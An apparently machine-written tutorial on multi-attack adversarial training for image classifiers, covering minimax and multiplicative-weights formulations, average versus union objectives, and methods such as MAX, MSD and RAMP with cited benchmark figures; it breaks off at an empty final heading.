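# Mixing attack strategies in adversarial training with online learning and game theory

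## Adversarial training as a game between a network and several attacks

Adversarial training is a way to make neural networks harder to fool. For each training input, a search procedure looks for a slightly altered version on which the network does badly, and the network then learns from that version. Researchers developed the method largely on image classifiers because the problem is easy to see there. A change that no person would notice can make the classifier mislabel an image it had labeled correctly. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

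Adversarial training that protects a network against one way of altering images often leaves it vulnerable to another, so anyone who expects several kinds of attack has to decide how much training to devote to each. Online learning, the theory of making repeated decisions as the results come in, offers rules for that decision, and game theory explains what those rules achieve.

### Training against one attack

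Training a network against small changes to its inputs requires defining which changes count as small. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines, for each input x, a set S(x) of altered versions that the attacker may use. Most work on images takes S(x) to be everything within some distance r of x, and three distances are common. Under an l-infinity limit, no pixel value may change by more than r, though all of them may change at once. Under an l2 limit, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed r. Under an l1 limit, the sum of the absolute changes may not exceed r, so an attacker can concentrate the entire change in a few pixels.

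The values of r are conventions. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses limits of 8/255 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1, on pixel values from 0 to 1. The benchmark study *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses 4/255, 2 and 75 on its six image collections and describes those values as standard too. Robustness figures are therefore hard to interpret without the limits used to measure them.

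With S(x) in place, adversarial training is a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of ℓ(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, f_θ(x′) is its output on the altered input, y is the correct label, and E is the average over the data. The loss ℓ, usually cross-entropy, is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. If the whole expression is close to zero, hardly any change inside S(x) can fool the network. Changes outside S(x) may still fool it, which is the source of most problems with single-attack training.

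For a deep network the inner problem has no exact solution that anyone can compute at reasonable cost. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in its l-infinity form repeats one step:

x_(k+1) = Π( x_k + α · sign(∇ ℓ(f_θ(x_k), y)) )

The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the input, and its sign shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. PGD moves every pixel by a small amount α in that direction. If the result falls outside S(x), the projection Π moves it to the nearest point inside. After K such steps, the network receives the altered image as a training example, and an ordinary gradient step updates θ. The attack steps account for most of the computation. With K set to 10, training takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization*.

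To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to every attack that relies on gradients alone. Later results gave less reason for optimism. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained networks on handwritten digits against l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks together and reached only 50% accuracy. They attributed this partly to gradient masking, in which the gradients stop pointing towards the damaging changes. Even a perfect search would also have covered only a single set S(x).

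### Why one attack is not enough

An attack strategy, or attack, is a procedure that alters an input, within stated limits, to make the network fail. We number the attacks that matter from 1 to K, so K now counts attacks rather than PGD steps. The attack loss L_i(θ) is the network's average loss when attack i alters every input to raise the loss as much as it can. Training against a single attack lowers one of these K losses but may not lower the others.

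*Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces* (Awasthi, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports a small experiment comparing attacks on pixel values with attacks on the coefficients of an image's discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the image as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. An attacker can slightly change the coefficients and transform back, producing a picture that looks unchanged to a person but may lie far outside the usual l-infinity limit on pixels. Awasthi and colleagues trained one network against each attack, with both attacks under l-infinity limits, and tested each network against both.

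| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy under pixel attack | Accuracy under DCT attack | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pixel attack | 44.0% | 27.3% | 80.2% |
| Trained on DCT attack | 11.8% | 51.9% | 74.9% |

The pixel-trained network loses about 17 points when attacked in the other representation. The DCT-trained network loses 40 and ends up barely above chance for ten classes. Variation between runs was under 1.5 points in every cell, so noise cannot explain either drop. There is reason to doubt that another network could reach 44% and 52% at once, because Tramèr and Boneh proved that in a simple statistical setting, increasing robustness to one type of change must reduce robustness to another.

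These are old numbers for a small benchmark, but the pattern has outlived them. Wang and colleagues started from a CIFAR-10 network with l-infinity training that classified 82.9% of unaltered images correctly. Averaged over l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks, its accuracy was 31.1%. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on a mix of 21 attacks lifted that average to between 52.9% and 54.0%, depending on the mixing method, so the network itself had room for much more than its original training had given it. (They report a similarly low average, 35.9%, against 18 further attacks such as fog, blur and JPEG compression. That figure deserves less weight, since they had tuned the strength of most of these attacks until this very network scored between 20% and 60%.)

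Training on the attacks one after another does not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned for three epochs on each attack in turn and recorded the change in accuracy against every attack, including the one just trained on. The changes summed to −0.355, a small net loss spread over many measurements, even though the training was meant to add robustness. Training on the l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks helped against most of the fog-and-blur attacks, but training on most of those reduced accuracy against the l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks.

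### The game

The learner and the attacker are roles in the game, so no real attacker is needed. The learner picks a network θ, and the attacker picks an attack i from the list. The learner's loss is L_i(θ) and the attacker gains the same amount, which makes the game zero-sum. Awasthi and colleagues set up their training problem in this form, with the learner looking for the θ that minimizes the largest L_i(θ).

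Take a learner with three networks to choose from and an attacker with two attacks:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Network B | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Network C | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A and B are specialists and C is a compromise. If the learner must choose one network and the attacker then picks the worst attack against it, the loss is 0.80 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.55 for C. C is therefore the best single choice, and its loss of 0.55 is the single-network optimum τ, the smallest worst-attack loss that any one network attains.

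If the attacker instead has to announce one attack first, the learner answers attack 1 with A and loses 0.20, or answers attack 2 with B and loses 0.30. The most loss the attacker can guarantee is therefore 0.30. Either side does much better by moving second, as long as both make fixed choices.

A mixed strategy removes that advantage. It is a probability distribution over a player's options: p over networks, q over attacks. Suppose the learner draws A with probability p_A and B otherwise. The expected losses are

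against attack 1: 0.2 p_A + 0.7 (1 − p_A) = 0.7 − 0.5 p_A

against attack 2: 0.8 p_A + 0.3 (1 − p_A) = 0.3 + 0.5 p_A

The first falls as p_A grows and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at p_A = 0.4. Drawing A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6 gives an expected loss of 0.5 against either attack. This is better than using C, even though A and B are each worse than C on their own. The result assumes that the attacker chooses an attack without knowing which network was drawn.

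No mixture of the networks, even one that includes C, can guarantee an average loss below 0.5. Suppose the attacker plays attack 1 with probability q_1. The average loss is then 0.8 − 0.6 q_1 for network A, 0.3 + 0.4 q_1 for network B, and 0.55 for network C regardless of q_1. At q_1 = 0.5, A and B both have a loss of 0.5 and C has 0.55, so every mixture of the three averages at least 0.5. The attacker can therefore force the loss up to 0.5, and the learner can keep it from going higher.

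This pair of strategies is an equilibrium because neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The equilibrium does not include C, even though C is the best single network.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that every zero-sum game with finitely many options has a solution of this kind. With M(p, q) for the expected loss,

min over p of max over q of M(p, q) = max over q of min over p of M(p, q)

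and the common number is the value of the game, 0.5 in the example. Once both sides may randomise, it no longer matters who moves first. The number of possible networks is of course infinite. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, work with finite games and remark that most of their results extend to infinite ones under mild further assumptions.

Awasthi and colleagues give the interpretation of the theorem that is useful for training. If for every weighting of the attacks some network does well on the weighted sum of losses, then some distribution over networks does well against all the attacks simultaneously. The premise involves one weighted objective at a time, which ordinary adversarial training can at least attempt to optimize.

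Attackers, like learners, sometimes need to randomise. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, studied a learner who picks one of several classifiers at random and an attacker who adds bounded noise to a single image. Noise that fools one classifier may not fool another. In some cases no single noise pattern within the limit fools them all, so the best attack is to draw a pattern at random from a well-chosen distribution.

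### Regret and multiplicative weights

A game with three rows and two columns can be solved with a few lines of algebra. With deep networks, nobody can write out the table because each row requires a training run. Repeated play can avoid this problem. Regret measures how well a player does in repeated play. It is how much less the player earned over T rounds than its best fixed option would have earned. Suppose the learner plays A twice while the attacker plays attack 1 and then attack 2. The attacker earns 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. Playing attack 2 in both rounds would have earned 1.6, so the attacker's regret is 0.6.

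Multiplicative weights is a simple rule that keeps regret low. Each attack starts with weight 1. After a round in which the learner has played network θ, the attacker updates every weight,

w_i ← w_i · exp(η L_i(θ)),

and plays each attack in the next round with probability proportional to its weight. The step size η governs how quickly the probabilities react. In the example, with η = 1, an even start and network A in the first round, the weights become e^0.2 and e^0.8, and the probabilities shift from 50:50 to about 35:65 in favour of the attack that A handles badly. The learner's best reply to that mix is B, which pushes the probabilities back the other way.

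*The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) traces the idea back to fictitious play, a procedure from the early 1950s in which each player chooses the single best reply to the opponent's past moves, and notes several independent rediscoveries since. Multiplicative weights can be seen as a softer version that shifts probability towards the better options without jumping to the best one. The paper's analysis assumes nothing about the payoffs except that their size is bounded. An opponent may choose them with full knowledge of the current probabilities, so the rule can be used against a network that has just been trained against those probabilities.

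Freund and Schapire turned the rule into a method for solving games. In their version the player with the weights suffers losses, so the weights of options with high losses shrink, and in every round the opponent replies with the option that causes the largest loss. They showed that each player's average strategy over the rounds gets arbitrarily close to optimal play, given enough rounds, and the argument also gives a short proof of the minimax theorem. Their later article, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), gives bounds that hold after any finite number of rounds and against any opponent. The averaging is essential because, in the example, the learner's best reply to a mix of attacks is always A or B outright, and neither is a good strategy alone. But each round of A moves the attacker's running totals 0.6 towards attack 2, and each round of B moves them 0.4 towards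 attack 1, so the totals stay level only if the learner plays A in 0.4 of the rounds and B in 0.6, which are the equilibrium proportions.

In adversarial training, the attacker usually has a short list of attacks and assigns a weight to each, and the learner responds by training a network against the weighted mix. Awasthi and colleagues designed their algorithm this way. Perdomo and Singer instead had a few fixed classifiers and an unlimited supply of noise patterns, so they put the weights on the classifiers and had the attacker search for the best response.

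## Choosing which worst case to train against

Training a network against K attacks produces K losses, which the designer must combine into one number to compare networks. The usual aim is to do well in the worst case, but "worst case" has two meanings, and the resulting losses can differ by a factor of up to K.

Write ℓ_i(θ; x) for the network's loss on a single input x after attack i has altered x as damagingly as it can. Then L_i(θ) = E[ℓ_i(θ; x)], and the three common objectives are

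average loss: (1/K) · Σ_i E[ℓ_i(θ; x)]

worst-attack loss: max over i of E[ℓ_i(θ; x)]

union loss: E[ max over i of ℓ_i(θ; x) ]

The worst-attack loss and the union loss differ only in the order of the maximum and the average. Under the worst-attack loss, the attacker picks one attack and uses it on every input. Under the union loss, the attacker picks again for each input, which amounts to searching the union of all the sets S_i(x) of permitted changes. Terminology in the literature is loose. For example, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) use "worst case over attacks" for the union loss in *Position*.

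The three losses always satisfy average ≤ worst-attack ≤ union. The first inequality holds because the mean of K numbers cannot exceed the largest of them. The second holds because each attack's loss ℓ_j on any input is at most the maximum over all attacks on that input, so its average over inputs, L_j, is at most the union loss. This is true for every attack, including the one with the largest L_j.

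They differ even on a set of four images. Suppose attack 1 fools the network only on the first image and attack 2 only on the second.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | wrong | right | right | right | 25% |
| Attack 2 | right | wrong | right | right | 25% |
| Worse of the two | wrong | wrong | right | right | 50% |

The average error and the worst-attack error are both 25%, while the union error is 50%. If both attacks had fooled the network on image 1, all three errors would be 25%.

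The multiplicative weights algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues uses the worst-attack loss, since it keeps one weight per attack for the whole dataset. In the example, an attacker with weights q_1 and q_2 gets 0.25 q_1 + 0.25 q_2, which is 25% for every mix. Reaching 50% would require separate weights for each image, with all the weight on attack 1 for the first image and on attack 2 for the second. Methods that train on the union run every attack on every image instead of using weights.

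### Average and union training, and why they fall short

Tramèr and Boneh introduced the two standard methods, AVG and MAX, which both run all K attacks on each image. AVG trains on all K altered versions, which minimises the average loss. MAX trains only on the version with the highest loss, which minimises the union loss. They compared both methods with specialist networks, each trained on a single attack, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. Some of their tests included a spatial attack that rotates an image by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to 3 pixels.

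| Dataset and attacks | Specialists, each on its own attack | AVG: each attack | AVG: union | MAX: each attack | MAX: union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: l-infinity, l1, l2 | 91.1, 78.5, 71.8 | 76.7, 53.9, 58.3 | 49.9 | 71.7, 62.6, 56.0 | 52.4 |
| MNIST: l-infinity, spatial | 91.4, 94.6 | 88.2, 86.4 | 82.9 | 89.6, 85.6 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-10: l-infinity, l1 | 71.0, 66.2 | 64.1, 60.8 | 59.4 | 65.7, 62.5 | 61.1 |
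| CIFAR-10: l-infinity, spatial | 71.0, 82.5 | 67.8, 78.2 | 65.2 | 69.6, 75.2 | 65.7 |

All figures are accuracies in percent. MAX has the higher union accuracy in every row, as expected, but by at most 2.5 points on 1,000 test images, so the individual differences are weak evidence. The gap between MAX and the specialists is much clearer. If one network could match every specialist and its failures overlapped as much as possible, its union accuracy would equal the weakest specialist's accuracy, such as 66.2% in the third row. MAX falls short of the weakest specialist's accuracy by about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 19 points in the first MNIST row.

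Part of the MNIST shortfall comes from gradient masking. Networks trained on l-infinity noise learn a threshold in their first layer, so a pixel has no effect until its value exceeds roughly the l-infinity limit. Most pixels in these images are zero, and l-infinity noise cannot raise them above the threshold. An l1 or l2 attacker can raise a few pixels that far, but the gradient is zero below the threshold, so PGD cannot use it to find which pixels to raise. Attacks that don't use gradients still found the damaging changes.

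Some of the conflict may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh proved their trade-off for an artificial problem with two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature x_0, which equals y with probability p_0 and −y otherwise, and d weak features, each normally distributed with mean yη and variance 1, where η is small when d is large. An l-infinity attacker with limit 2η can shift every weak feature from mean yη to mean −yη, so that together they point to the wrong label. An l1 attacker with limit 2 can use the whole limit to flip the sign of x_0.

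An input with label +1 after the l-infinity attack has exactly the same distribution as an input with label −1 after the l1 attack. In both cases x_0 is +1 with probability p_0, and the weak features have mean −η. Any accuracy a classifier gains on one of these inputs it therefore loses on the other, and the same is true with the labels swapped. Its average error over the two attacks is thus at least 50%, no better than always answering +1, and by the ordering above its worst-attack and union errors are also at least 50%. Tramèr and Boneh proved a nearly as strong result for l-infinity noise and spatial changes. They also caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data, so the theorem makes a trade-off on photographs plausible but does not prove it.

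### Blends that escape the list

A list of attacks can include two attacks but not their combination. Tramèr and Boneh's affine attack combines two attacks by splitting one budget between them. For some β between 0 and 1, it applies a change within β times the first attack's limit, then a change within 1 − β times the second's. Against a linear classifier, the damage an l_p attack can do is proportional to its budget. If two l_p attacks can do damage D_1 and D_2 at full budget, their combination does at most β·D_1 + (1 − β)·D_2, which never exceeds the larger of D_1 and D_2. The damage from a rotation is not proportional to its budget, and a combination that includes one can be stronger than either attack alone.

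Tramèr and Boneh's experiments with MAX-trained networks roughly match this. Blending l-infinity noise with spatial changes cut accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Blending l-infinity with l1 noise on CIFAR-10 cut it only from 61.1% to 58.0%, which they count as no real gain for the attacker. Union training on a list of attacks therefore gives no assurance against blends of those attacks when one is spatial.

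Dai and colleagues describe a harsher version in which the attacker applies the attacks one after another, each at full strength, and chooses the most damaging sequence. A designer can add a particular blend to the list as attack K + 1, and multiplicative weights will work as before, but varying β alone gives infinitely many blends, so the list cannot include them all.

### Searching the union directly

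MAX runs its attack searches separately and compares only their end points. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) replaced them with a single search, multi steepest descent (MSD), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. At each step, MSD computes the gradient of the loss at the current altered image and derives three candidate moves. The l-infinity move changes every pixel by the same amount, the l2 move follows the gradient, and the l1 move concentrates on the few pixels with the largest gradients. MSD projects each candidate back into its own permitted set, evaluates the network on all three, and continues from the one with the highest loss. The search can therefore follow an l1 step with an l-infinity step. Each chosen image still satisfies at least one of the three limits, so MSD, unlike an affine attack, never leaves the union of the permitted sets.

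In Maini and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, MSD reached a union accuracy of 58.4%, against 42.1% for MAX and 34.9% for AVG. On CIFAR-10, MSD reached 47.0%, MAX 34.9% and AVG 40.6%. AVG's lead over MAX on CIFAR-10 is odd, since MAX is the one that targets the union. Maini and colleagues attribute it to training runs that settled in poor local minima. MAX was hard to tune, and on MNIST only 10% of its hyperparameter settings passed 40%, while about 40% of MSD's settings passed 50%.

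Later measurements remove most of MSD's lead. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) lists CIFAR-10 results over five training runs, with baseline figures taken from earlier work by Croce and Hein. The evaluation used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Union accuracy was 44.0% ± 0.7 for MAX, 43.9% ± 0.8 for MSD and 40.1% ± 0.8 for AVG. MSD probably made union training easier to get right, but a well-tuned MAX probably performs equally well.

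Jiang and Singh's own method, RAMP, starts from the observation that a network quickly forgets. A single epoch of fine-tuning on l1 examples removed much of the l-infinity robustness that a CIFAR-10 network had acquired earlier. RAMP first selects the two attacks whose permitted sets have the largest volume, at the usual CIFAR-10 limits l-infinity and l1, and ignores the third on the grounds that the other two mostly cover it. For each batch it then

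1. runs both attacks on every image;
2. computes the cross-entropy on whichever altered version is worse, as MAX does;
3. finds the images that the network still classifies correctly under the first attack, and on those adds a penalty (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) for predicting something different under the second;
4. updates the network on the sum, with a factor λ on the penalty.

When training from scratch, RAMP adds a step to protect accuracy on unaltered images. In each epoch it trains one copy of the network on ordinary images and another on altered ones, then compares the two updates layer by layer. In layers where the updates point in broadly the same direction, it blends part of the ordinary update into the one from altered images; in other layers it discards the ordinary update.

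RAMP's best from-scratch result at the usual limits is 44.6% ± 0.6, too close to MAX's to distinguish given the error bars. RAMP has a clearer lead over E-AT when fine-tuning larger networks, by 1.7 to 4.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 to 5.7 on ImageNet. But E-AT, which trains on a randomly chosen l1 or l-infinity attack, needs less computation, and this comparison does not include MAX. When Jiang and Singh fine-tuned a smaller network with MAX under altered limits, it came within 0.3 points of RAMP. The evidence therefore favours training on the union over training on the average, but gives less support for choosing one union method over another.

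### The scale of the payoff

All these objectives compare losses across attacks, so they depend on how those losses are scaled, starting with the attack budgets. E-AT never trains on l2 examples, so when Jiang and Singh raised the l2 limit from 0.5 to 1.5, its union accuracy fell from 42.4% to 25.5%, the same as its accuracy against l2 alone. RAMP, which had switched to the l2 and l-infinity pair, kept 37.1%. Maini and colleagues tuned the budget to get a reasonable AVG network on MNIST, training with an l1 limit of 12 but testing at 10. In the game, a larger budget raises that attack's payoff against every network, so training puts more weight on it.

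The worst attack by cross-entropy can also differ from the worst by error rate. Suppose attack 1 fools the network on 10% of images and gives the correct label a probability of only 0.001 on those images, a cross-entropy of 6.9. Attack 2 fools it on 40% of images but leaves the correct label with a probability of 0.4, a cross-entropy of 0.92. If the loss on all other images is close to zero, the average losses are about 0.69 for attack 1 and 0.37 for attack 2. Multiplicative weights using cross-entropy as the loss will therefore shift training towards attack 1, although attack 2 causes four times as many errors.

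The choice of loss also affects how many rounds the guarantee requires. Awasthi and colleagues assume losses between 0 and some maximum R, and the number of rounds required for a given regret error ε grows with R². For error rates, R is 1. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so the theorem applies only if the designer caps it, and a cap of 6.9 requires about 48 times as many rounds as error rates do.

A third option is to normalise the errors, for example by subtracting the error of each attack's specialist. This can reverse a ranking. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 test with l-infinity and spatial attacks, MAX has the better worst-attack accuracy, at 69.6% against 67.8% for AVG. Relative to the specialists, however, MAX loses 1.4 points on l-infinity attacks and 7.3 on spatial attacks, while AVG loses 3.2 and 4.3, so AVG has the smaller worst-case loss. Raw errors are the natural payoff if a mistake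 is equally harmful whichever attack caused it. Subtracting the specialist's error makes sense if one attack is so hard that it would otherwise take up most of the training with little improvement.

### Does cross-entropy break the game?

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) make a more basic objection to cross-entropy in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. The learner aims to reduce classification errors and the attacker to increase them, but the error on each example is either 0 or 1, so it provides no useful gradient. The usual substitute, cross-entropy, is an upper bound on the error when suitably scaled. Minimizing it helps the learner because lowering an upper bound also limits the error, but the attacker can maximize it without causing a single mistake.

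Their counterexample uses a problem with many classes. One altered image makes the network spread its probability almost evenly, with the correct class marginally ahead. Another makes it put just under half on the correct class and just over half on a wrong one. With ten classes, the cross-entropy is about 2.3 for the first image and 0.69 for the second. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first image, which the network classifies correctly, over the second, which it misclassifies.

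Robey and colleagues therefore give the players different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum. For each wrong class j, the attacker searches for the altered image that maximises the margin f_θ(x′)_j − f_θ(x′)_y, the amount by which the network's score for j exceeds its score for the correct label y. The attacker then keeps the image with the largest margin across all wrong classes. A positive margin means a mistake, and if the largest possible margin is not positive, no permitted change can make the network misclassify the image. The learner still minimises cross-entropy, but on the images this attacker finds. This method takes more computation because each image needs one search per wrong class, which means nine searches on CIFAR-10.

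The method works well as an attack: on nine strong CIFAR-10 networks, 30 steps gave accuracy estimates within 0.17 points of those from AutoAttack, which used more steps and several restarts. When used for training, it mainly prevents robust overfitting, the decline in robustness on test images late in training. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the accuracy of an ordinary PGD-trained network fell from 46.7% at its best checkpoint to 39.9% at the last, while that of the margin-trained network fell from 45.7% to 45.4%. Under a stronger version of PGD, however, the best checkpoints scored 44.4% and 44.3%, so the method adds little if ordinary training is already stopped at its best checkpoint.

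These experiments involve a single l-infinity attack. With several attacks, the designer could update the attack weights using error rates and still train the network on cross-entropy. The attacker's regret bound would still hold, because it applies to any bounded payoffs. But the comparison with the single-network optimum τ would not follow, because it requires the learner to come close to minimising the same quantity that the attacker maximises.

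### What speaks for each objective

The average loss suits distortions that occur with known frequencies, because the mean weighted by those frequencies is the expected loss. It also tends to preserve accuracy on unaltered images. In Jiang and Singh's comparison, AVG had 84.6% accuracy on these images and MAX had 80.4%. But the average can hide an almost complete failure against one attack. Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST network trained only on l2 attacks averaged 46.7% accuracy over three attacks, but its accuracy against l-infinity was 0.4%.

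The union loss is the right one for an opponent who can examine each input and try every attack, so Dai and colleagues favour it, along with the loss under composed attacks, for security-critical uses. A low union loss also guarantees that the other two are low. It requires K searches for every training image, which sampling a single attack at a time would avoid.

The worst-attack loss suits an opponent who picks one attack and uses it on every image, or a specification that sets a minimum accuracy against each named attack. It requires only K averages, which can be estimated from a modest sample of images, and it is the objective for which regret bounds over a short list of attacks are informative. Union accuracy falls further below accuracy against the worst single attack when different attacks fool the network on different images. The gap was 1.4 to 4.0 points in Tramèr and Boneh's multi-attack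 networks and 1.0 to 8.9 points in those of Maini and colleagues. But all of these networks were trained on the average or the union. The worst-attack loss does not reward a network for confining its failures to the same images, so training on it could widen the gap, and a designer who chooses it should also measure union accuracy.

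## Running multiplicative weights over a fixed list of attacks

Multiplicative weights turns the problem of finding a low worst-attack loss into a series of ordinary training problems, one per round, each with its own weighting of the attacks. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) proved how close the outcome comes to the single-network optimum τ. The theorem applies beyond adversarial training, to any K loss functions with values between 0 and 1. The paper's motivating example was a classifier that reads characters under several kinds of distortion.

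### The algorithm

The theorem assumes a training oracle, a procedure that takes attack probabilities q_1, …, q_K and returns a network θ̂ whose weighted loss is within a factor α ≥ 1 of the smallest possible:

Σ_i q_i L_i(θ̂) ≤ α · min over θ of Σ_i q_i L_i(θ)

A perfect oracle has α = 1. In practice, an adversarial training run replaces the oracle. It attacks each training image in all K ways and minimises the weighted sum of the resulting losses.

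Given an oracle, a step size η and a number of rounds T, the algorithm is:

1. Give every attack the weight w_i = 1.
2. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights to get this round's probabilities q_t(i).
3. Call the training oracle on those probabilities. It returns the network θ_t.
4. Measure all K attack losses L_i(θ_t).
5. Multiply each weight w_i by exp(η L_i(θ_t)).
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are T networks, and return their uniform mixture, which draws one of θ_1, …, θ_T with probability 1/T for each use.

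After t rounds, the weight of attack i is the exponential of η times its total loss so far, so the attacker only needs to store K running totals. In each round, the attacker sets the attack probabilities first, and the learner responds knowing them. The output is a mixture of all T networks, and the guarantee applies to that mixture but not to the last network alone.

### The guarantee and its proof

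For losses between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues' theorem states that the mixture satisfies

max over i of (1/T) Σ_t L_i(θ_t) ≤ ατ + sqrt(2 ln K / T)

The left side is the mixture's expected loss under the attack that is worst for it. Each L_i(θ_t) is computed by running attack i against θ_t itself, so the bound covers an opponent who chooses the type of attack before a network is drawn from the mixture but sees that network before altering the input.

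The proof combines a regret bound for the attacker with the oracle assumption for the learner. The regret bound follows the full derivation for the same algorithm in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026).

**Regret.** Let m_t = Σ_i q_t(i) L_i(θ_t) be the weighted loss in round t, and let W_t be the sum of the weights at the start of that round, so W_1 = K. Step 5 multiplies the sum by

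W_(t+1) / W_t = Σ_i q_t(i) exp(η L_i(θ_t)) ≤ exp(η m_t + η²/8)

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on the average exponential of a quantity that stays within an interval, here from 0 to 1. Multiplying these factors over all T rounds gives

W_(T+1) ≤ K · exp(η Σ_t m_t + T η²/8)

The sum of the weights is also at least as large as any one of them, and the final weight of attack i is exp(η Σ_t L_i(θ_t)). Putting this on the left, taking logarithms and dividing by ηT gives, for every attack i,

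(1/T) Σ_t L_i(θ_t) ≤ (1/T) Σ_t m_t + ln K / (ηT) + η/8

The attacker earned m_t in round t and would have earned L_i(θ_t) by always playing attack i. The last two terms therefore bound the attacker's average regret.

The oracle returned the network θ_t, so m_t is at most α times the smallest weighted loss any network attains under the probabilities q_t.

**Comparison with τ.** Some network θ* attains the single-network optimum, which means that all K of its attack losses are at most τ. Any weighted average of those losses is then at most τ too, and the smallest weighted loss over all networks can only be lower. Hence m_t ≤ ατ in every round, and substituting this into the regret bound gives

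max over i of (1/T) Σ_t L_i(θ_t) ≤ ατ + ln K / (ηT) + η/8

The last step is to choose η. A small step size makes the attacker slow to find the worst attack, which increases the term ln K / (ηT), while a large one makes it overreact, which increases η/8. With η = sqrt(2 ln K / T), the two terms add up to 0.625 times sqrt(2 ln K / T), which is smaller than the theorem requires. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) use this step size and get the same constant as Chen and colleagues.

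Chen and colleagues set η to half that value, sqrt(ln K / (2T)). By the argument above, this gives 1.06 times the stated bound, a difference too small to matter in practice. The step size that minimises the sum is sqrt(8 ln K / T), four times theirs, and it reduces the regret error to sqrt(ln K / (2T)), half of what the theorem states.

### Where convexity would have entered

The proof does not use convexity in θ. The regret bound holds for any K losses between 0 and 1 in each round, however they were produced. The comparison with τ uses only the fact that an average of numbers cannot exceed their maximum. The difficulty of training a deep network enters the proof only through the oracle assumption, which nobody has proved for such networks.

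This is unusual among convergence results for multi-attack training. Wang and colleagues, for example, analyse methods that train on one randomly chosen attack per step, and they assume strong convexity, which means that a training step from any parameters heads towards a unique minimiser and that the gradient's size is at least proportional to the distance from it. Deep networks do not satisfy this assumption. Wang and colleagues also assume that the attack probabilities, averaged over time, converge to fixed values. Chen and colleagues' theorem needs neither assumption, but it requires a nearly optimal network in every round, whereas Wang and colleagues' methods take ordinary gradient steps.

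If the losses were convex in θ, averaging the parameters of the T networks would produce a single network with the same guarantee. Without convexity, the guarantee applies only to the mixture, and Chen and colleagues show that finding a single solution that does as well is NP-hard in general.

A mixture of networks can also do better than τ, and the proof extends to this case. If a mixture's expected loss is at most v against every attack, its weighted loss is at most v for any attack probabilities. At least one network in the mixture does no worse than the mixture's average, so the smallest weighted loss is also at most v, and v can replace τ in the bound. Chen and colleagues state this as a separate theorem, with the value of the game as the benchmark. In the example with networks A, B and C, this lowers the benchmark from 0.55 to 0.50.

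### Additive errors

Freund and Schapire's original method assumed an exact best response. According to *Randomized Strategies for Robust Combinatorial Optimization* (2018), Krause and coauthors and then Chen and colleagues extended it to responses within a factor α of the best. Awasthi and colleagues use an additive error instead, which is easier to combine with the other errors in a training run. Their oracle returns a network whose weighted loss is within δ of the minimum. For losses between 0 and R, they show that a number of rounds of order R² ln K / ε² is enough for

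max over i of (1/T) Σ_t L_i(θ_t) ≤ τ + ε + δ

Only the oracle step of the proof changes, from m_t ≤ ατ to m_t ≤ τ + δ. When losses range up to R, the two terms ln K / (ηT) and η/8 become the regret error ε. Awasthi and colleagues give a step size of order ε/R, which is right if the designer first divides every loss by R. For unscaled losses, the step size must be of order ε/R², or the weights change too much when R is large.

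Running more rounds reduces ε but does not change δ or α. If the oracle has α = 2 and τ = 0.5, the theorem's bound is vacuous because ατ = 1, the largest possible loss. An additive error of δ = 0.05 adds 0.05 to the bound for any τ.

Jabbari's version allows a different error in each round, and only the average error enters the bound, so one failed training run among a hundred has a limited effect. The setting is recourse, or advising people such as rejected loan applicants on what to change to be accepted. Several similarly accurate models replace the attacks, and the recommended change replaces the network. When the models are small decision trees, an optimisation solver can return both a solution and a lower bound on the best weighted loss. The oracle's error is at most the difference between the solution's weighted loss and this lower bound.

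Even with those certificates, Jabbari's algorithm performed better than it could guarantee. With 12 trees and 100 rounds, it found a change that satisfied every tree in 88.5% of cases, but the certified gap did not reach its target of 0.005 in any of them. With a deep network, the designer usually has no useful lower bound, so δ is unknown.

### Five rounds of the example

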